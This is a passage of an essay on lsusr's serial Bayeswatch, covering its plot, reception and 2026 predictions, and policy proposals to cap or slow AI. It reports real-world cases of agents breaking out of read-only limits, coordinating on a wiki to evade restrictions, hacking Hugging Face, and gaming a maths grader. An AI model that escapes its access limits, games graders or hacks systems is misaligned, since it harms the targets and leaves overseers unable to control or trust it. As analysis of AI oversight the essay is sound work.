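In *Bayeswatch 11* (lsusr, 2021), Vi gives the clearest explanation of why suppression is failing. She visits the collective during her medical leave and talks to Trinity, who has been buying tanks. Vi tells her that Bayeswatch holds AI back through a monopoly on force, which works only while ordinary people can't coordinate against it. The organisation survived the takeover attempt, but everyone has now seen how close it came to falling, and its threats are less credible.

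Vi wants to join the hivemind. Her lifelong salary depends on never speaking or writing about her employer, but nobody thought to forbid her from merging minds. She inspects the equipment for a long time, then tells the notary that a hivemind can use a directional amplifier to steal a newcomer's body, and that this collective has one. Trinity protests that they never use it and switches it off.

With the device off, the transfer runs both ways. Vi finds five mindless brains and a sixth with an ego. The five side with her, the sixth ego shatters, and "then there was only Vi". Some readers wondered what gave her the advantage, and one thought the stolen brains were taking revenge on the mind that had enslaved them. lsusr originally wrote that Vi expected to meet six unified consciousnesses, but deleted the line when a reader questioned it. The deletion makes it more likely that she planned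 the whole thing.

Vi has now done to the collective roughly what it did to Trinity. Her victims may be better off, though nobody asks them. Vi again says she did it because someone has to save the world.

### The Singularity War

"The Singularity War" covers the collapse of the old order in a few lines.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | The cyberwar ends, and no unaugmented human ever again leads an organisation of more than a million people |
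| 6 hours | Missiles destroy every significant chip factory |
| 6 days | The last aircraft carriers and battleships are gone |
| 6 weeks | The last F-15 and J-20 fighter jets are gone |
| 6 months later | Factories are mass-producing analogue radios |

The missiles limit computing hardware in a way Bayeswatch never managed, but by then AIs are already running armies. Soldiers report over the radio that the Baltic and Transsiberian AIs accuse each other of going rogue. Bayeswatch has lost its chain of command, and when someone asks who is in charge, Vi says she is.

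She sets up headquarters in the fortress at Natanz, with a command-and-control AI in a cave beside the mainframe of her hivemind. She has taken over her enemy's base and relies on the kind of machine she once destroyed. The officers see Trinity there, talking to Vi as if they were two people. Trinity and Vi don't need to talk, but the habit keeps the collective sane and the officers calm.

Then Miriam arrives, having spent the war hunting Sherine. Vi asks whether she killed Sherine. Miriam says they came to a mutual understanding, and Vi draws her pistol and greets her as Sherine. Sherine has used a directional amplifier to take over Miriam's body. She releases a bioweapon that kills everyone in the room. Vi's mind presumably survives in the rest of the collective, since Trinity still has her access codes in the final instalment.

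lsusr never reveals who started the war. A reader who pieced the plot together considered Vi, then ruled her out because she would probably have won if she had controlled both the rising AIs and the forces loyal to Bayeswatch. That left Sherine's part in it. The reader saw four possibilities: she was behind the singularity, she preferred it to Vi, she hoped a third faction would beat them both, or she thought humanity was doomed and wanted revenge. The reader leaned towards the first because of her em's last words.

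A hymn about good government is weak evidence that she started a world war, although her apparent part in the earlier takeover adds to it. The quarrel between the Baltic and Transsiberian AIs suggests instead that there were several rival machines with no single owner. There may also have been no plot. Vi had already seen that the threat of force was losing its credibility and that private groups were arming, and in those conditions a false alarm could have started the war.

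### What the delay was for

lsusr's conclusion is that a slowdown can only be temporary. People have to solve alignment before cheap AIs become powerful enough to take over or throw civilisation into chaos. As AI gets cheaper, more people can build a dangerous one, and Bayeswatch has to catch them all.

A simple model shows what this means for the organisation's methods. Suppose that each year there is a chance *a* that researchers solve alignment and a chance *b* that suppression collapses, and that both never happen in the same year. If these chances stay the same, the probability that the solution comes first is

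a / (a + b)

If the risk of collapse and the chance of a solution are both 2% a year, humanity has an even chance of surviving. If Bayeswatch becomes more ruthless and cuts the risk of collapse to 1%, but frightens or kills so many researchers that the chance of a solution also falls to 1%, the odds are still even. People get more years before one or the other happens, which is worth something, but they are no more likely to survive. If *b* rises over time, as lsusr expects, the slower research becomes a serious problem.

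The serial's characters put a great deal of effort into *b*, but hardly any of them work on *a*, apart from the alignment researchers Vi came to despise. Bayeswatch's habit of killing computer scientists probably hindered that work.

In "Spaceship," Baltic forces will overrun headquarters within an hour. Colonel Qiang can hold them off for perhaps two if he sacrifices everything he has, and he wants to know what for. Trinity calls in Eitan's debt and asks him to use the space laser to clear a path through the debris in orbit. Qiang assumes she plans to evacuate people and is surprised that the ship's life support is ready so soon. She tells him it never will be. She gave up on life support months ago and continued the project only as propaganda, although it was the reason he agreed to work for her.

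The ship is a von Neumann machine. It can build copies of itself from whatever materials it finds, so it could spread from star to star without a crew. "Space is for our children", Trinity tells Qiang. He has just learned that she lied to him, but he gives her the two hours anyway.

Vi once told Sherine that an AI could threaten all life in the future lightcone. Her collective is now about to send a self-copying machine out into it, and lsusr doesn't reveal what the machine will try to do or whether anyone has aligned it.

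## Reception on LessWrong and the author's verdict in 2026

*Bayeswatch* has a small audience, almost all of it on LessWrong, where users vote posts up or down to produce a score called karma. In an April 2025 copy of *Fiction*, the thirteen numbered instalments have between 34 and 106 karma, with a median of 51.

| Instalment | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Jewish Space Laser | 90 | 13 |
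| 2. Puppy Muffins | 79 | 11 |
| 3. A Study in Scarlet | 55 | 6 |
| 4. Mousetrap | 47 | 2 |
| 5. Hivemind | 50 | 18 |
| 6. Mechwarrior | 52 | 8 |
| 6.5. Therapy | 18 | 1 |
| 7. Wildfire | 51 | 6 |
| 8. Antimatter | 34 | 6 |
| 9. Zombies | 45 | 15 |
| 9.5. Rest & Relaxation | 32 | 1 |
| 10. Spyware | 106 | 7 |
| 11. Parabellum | 38 | 12 |
| 12. The Singularity War | 37 | 8 |
| 13. Spaceship | 56 | 4 |

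The scores drop from 90 to 47 over the first four instalments, probably because the serial was losing readers. lsusr's *Luna Lovegood* similarly fell from 153 points to 56 over eleven parts. "Spyware" broke the pattern, perhaps because readers can enjoy a comedy about bots without knowing the plot. It also had ten days to itself before the next instalment. The three lowest-scoring numbered instalments, "Antimatter", "The Singularity War" and "Parabellum", each came out a day before or after another one, so some readers may have missed them, including lsusr's argument for a global cap in "Antimatter".

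The number of comments did not track the scores. "Hivemind" drew the most comments, 18, with a middling score, while "Spyware" drew only seven. People seem to have commented when a story puzzled or upset them.

These scores are decent for the forum but not high. The median for *Luna Lovegood* is 93, and "Effective Evil", a single story that lsusr published three weeks after the finale, has 109, more than any part of *Bayeswatch*. Two stories by other users from the second half of 2021, "Working With Monsters" and "Feature Selection", have 247 and 322. Stories about unaligned AI could also score high. "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", a 2022 story on that subject by the essayist Gwern, has 407.

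Karma is a crude measure, though. LessWrong gives heavier votes to users with more karma, so nobody can tell from 51 points how many people voted or read to the end. A vote for "Antimatter" could come from someone who found the case for a global cap convincing or from someone who liked the fight scenes. In LessWrong's annual review, users reassess older posts. The first part of *Luna Lovegood* received a review, but no instalment of *Bayeswatch* did. Outside LessWrong and its mirror site, GreaterWrong, the serial seems to have received almost no discussion.

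### Puns and thin scenery

One reader of the finale said they "came for the puns, stayed for the story". Another called the argument between Vi and Sherine a "meta-cliffhanger", because only the next episode could show which genre the story belonged to.

The best criticism also came in the comments on "Zombies". A reader who always looked forward to lsusr's fiction had started to find this world "underpainted". The prose reminded this reader of the science-fiction novelists William Gibson and Peter Watts, who also use clipped sentences and sudden cuts. But Gibson and Watts first put a lot of work into building a setting, which gives them material to cut. lsusr had moved the action to Iran and supplied little more than a place name, a surname and a mention of the Israelis.

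The criticism is fair, and it applies to more than the scenery. *Bayeswatch* is about the downsides of suppressing AI, but it shows hardly any ordinary people living under the suppression. Readers see how it affects Vi, but not how it affects a hospital or a small software firm, or whether the public likes Bayeswatch.

Some readers did enjoy working with so little detail. One had always assumed that quick cuts were for people with short attention spans, and realised from another comment on "Zombies" that they let an author hide things. The trick in "Mechwarrior" would fail if the forest were described in more detail. Readers also proofread the stories. When one noticed that Vi "didn't wait for her translator" in a scene where she had left her electronics behind, lsusr admitted the continuity error and changed the line.

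### Escapes and break-ins

In 2026 lsusr reviewed each instalment and noted which predictions had come true. AI art hadn't been good enough to illustrate the stories in 2021, so lsusr added AI illustrations now, even though the serial's agents burn AI paintings.

Few of the predictions have dates, so they are hard to score, and some would have been difficult to get wrong. For example, lsusr places the founding of Bayeswatch only in "the 20s", a decade with three years left.

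When lsusr wrote the serial, a misaligned AI breaking containment was science fiction. lsusr's verdict is that recent events at OpenAI and Anthropic have changed that. OpenAI's record alone supports this verdict. In 2026 its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an independent investigation by Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety organisations Redwood Research and METR. They estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the incident, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

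The attack also supports lsusr's claim to have foreseen that AIs would cut through human-written software "like a knife through butter". It took seven hundred agents, but agents are cheap to run. lsusr had also thought through a consequence of the prediction: in "Mousetrap", Miriam and her mentor have to go to the compound in person because of bad software. The prediction wasn't daring, however, since human hackers had been getting through human-written software for decades, and anyone who expected capable AIs could expect them to be good at it.

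lsusr did not foresee how dependent the investigators would be. Miriam has clearance for every door. Greenblatt and colleagues made some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to go through and used AI agents to help, but MINT Research notes that those agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. Bayeswatch's rule against all-robot forces looks sensible here.

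### A message on a wiki

The closest match to anything in the serial is a smaller incident that Jack Clark describes in *Import AI 472*. In mid-June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agents had a task that required them to look things up online. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to use it to post on an obscure German wiki, where researchers later found 18,000 of their posts. The agents asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out.

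This closely resembles the scarlet roof in Glasgow. In both cases, a system that should only take in information makes a mark on the outside world, in a place where few people will look. It also bears on the idea lsusr is proudest of, that AIs could be stateless. That idea is weak as a forecast, because GPT-3 was already stateless in 2020. But the wiki agents left many notes for each other, much as the weather oracle may have used the red paint to leave a note for itself.

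They wanted to do well on their task and were willing to cheat, which is a more ordinary motive than the one Vi imagines for the weather oracle. There were also a great many of them, while lsusr's rogue machines mostly work alone.

Clark also reports an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents, all running the same model, 71 mathematics problems and told them not to cheat. After about an hour they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. The agents split up as follows:

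| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Used the exploit | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and raised the alarm | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

According to lsusr, different kinds of AI may need different solutions. But these agents had the same model and instructions and behaved in opposite ways, partly because of what they saw the others getting away with. Miriam could diagnose the barbell factory from a description of the AI's job, but she could not have predicted from such a description which of these agents would cheat.

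### Vi's job

lsusr also claims to have predicted, with Vi's part in "Mechwarrior", that people would make the high-level decisions for AI agents. In 2026 lsusr manages several agents that write software, and has never written a line of code by hand for the current employer. The company's consensus is that AI has made it between 10 and 1,000 times faster at writing code, which is a very wide range, but even the bottom of it would be a big change.

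This is probably the best prediction in the serial, and lsusr gives it too little credit. lsusr doesn't review the agents' code and couldn't, because it is in a programming language lsusr can't read. Like Vi at her infrared display, lsusr can refuse but can't see what to refuse. The whistleblowers in the DeepMind experiment had the opposite problem, since they noticed and reported the cheating but nobody was watching the feedback channel in real time.

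lsusr thinks the singularity has already started, since AI that speeds up programming this much must be helping to build better AI. If so, "The Singularity War" got the feel of it wrong. In the story the decisive cyberwar takes six minutes. lsusr lived through the real beginning and doesn't know exactly when it was.

### The virus and the misses

lsusr bases the claim to have predicted that biological threats would be among the first from powerful AI on Z-Day, though the zombies were only there for fun. AI companies do worry about such threats. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. But there the AI helps a person who wants the weapon, whereas on Z-Day the AI acts for itself. The order of events is also wrong so far. In the serial, the first strong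 AI to go rogue makes a virus, but in 2026 agents were already hacking a company without any Z-Day before it. lsusr was also writing in the second year of the Covid pandemic, when a virus was the obvious disaster to choose.

lsusr says the worst mistake was underrating language models, which is why they come into the story so late. Even Sherine's em was less of a leap than it looks, because lsusr was already getting controlled behaviour out of language models by giving them a personality modelled on one person.

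lsusr also admits to having "totally missed" drones. That's slightly too harsh, since Miriam does discuss sending one into the compound in "Mousetrap". What the serial lacks is cheap flying weapons in large numbers. They would have been a safe bet, because drones had already played a large part in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan.

*Bayeswatch* also got something wrong that isn't on lsusr's list. Most of its dangerous machines belong to small firms, lone engineers or people in hiding, but the agents that escaped in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, one of the most famous companies in the world. This makes a big difference to how anyone would suppress AI, because regulators already know where to find OpenAI.

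### A cap or a brake

lsusr says that the AI alignment community has now arrived at the policy of "Antimatter", a global regime to cap AI development. Some people have certainly arrived there. After the escapes, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *TIME* for a US ban on training runs larger than the ones that had produced the escaped models, along with an agreement with China that each side could verify. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the proposal, which also includes public disclosure of the models that companies use internally. There is even a detailed draft of an international agreement to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

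Other proposals stop well short of a cap. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior people at the major Western laboratories, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Both ask for the ability to slow down, which people can support while disagreeing about when to use it. MINT Research also reports that two OpenAI employees said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing its research to improve security. "Antimatter" is about why one firm slowing down by itself isn't enough.

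lsusr is right about the direction but overstates how far people have gone. The prediction is still more impressive than the one about hacking, because few people in alignment were discussing policy in 2021 and that could easily have continued. lsusr doesn't say whether the benefits of regulation now outweigh the drawbacks, but the old objection that it was too early to regulate no longer applies.

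A cap like Lovely's would also be easier to enforce than the one in the serial, as long as only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. If dangerous training becomes cheap, the enforcers will have to look for people like the cloners of Yamongala.

### The claim to be first

lsusr describes *AI 2027* as the most popular story of its type and *Bayeswatch* as the first. By this type lsusr means stories about AI under an international treaty that limits powerful systems, written to influence policy. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

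The description doesn't fit *AI 2027* very well. Its main story is a race between the United States and China, with no treaty restraining either country. The scenario then splits into two endings. The race continues in one, while in the other the American developers slow down for some months and rebuild their AI so that people can understand and oversee it. Both endings include a deal between the two countries, but only after the AIs have become extremely capable, and the AIs do much of the negotiating.

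lsusr is on firmer ground in comparing how the two works treat a slowdown. In both, it only buys time. The developers in *AI 2027* spend that time on alignment, which hardly anyone in *Bayeswatch* does.

lsusr doesn't mention a closer resemblance, between "Zombies" and the race ending of *AI 2027*. In that ending, an AI quietly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. In "Zombies", soldiers unknowingly carry the Z-Day virus until a chemical signal makes them collapse.

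The two works were also produced very differently. Kokotajlo's team drew on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, according to the introduction to *AI 2027*, while lsusr worked from a pun with some help from a friend. Kokotajlo had already tried this kind of forecasting in "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account that he published in August 2021, during the three-month gap in *Bayeswatch*. It appeared three months after lsusr's first instalment and a month before "Antimatter".

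If the type is simply fiction about policing AI, it existed decades before lsusr's serial. In Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the Turing police watch for AIs that try to outgrow their limits, and they arrest the hero for conspiring to augment one. One character says every AI has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead, which is more or less a built-in e-bomb. Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set long after a holy war that led to a ban on thinking machines. Neither novelist was trying to influence AI policy in the way lsusr means. *Bayeswatch* may well be the first serial about the downsides of an AI slowdown written in the hope of influencing the debate, but that is a much smaller category than the one *AI 2027* made famous.

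lsusr also notes that both works end with interstellar colonisation on a very short timescale. Trinity's ship is closer to the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which machines spread through space after the people are dead. By 2026 the research group Forethought was working on the problem that "Spaceship" leaves behind, which is how to control self-copying probes once they are too far away for anyone to call them back. Its answer, as Clark describes it, is to send a superintelligent "nightwatchman" with every probe. The nightwatchman would keep overwhelming power in the new colony, stop anyone there from building a malicious or unaligned superintelligence, and let further probes leave only if they carried a copy of itself.

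That would be another Bayeswatch, with a branch in every star system and no human agents. Sherine would recognise the drawbacks. If its rules were too broad, it would be a permanent, oppressive government, and if every copy had the same flaw, they could all fail together.
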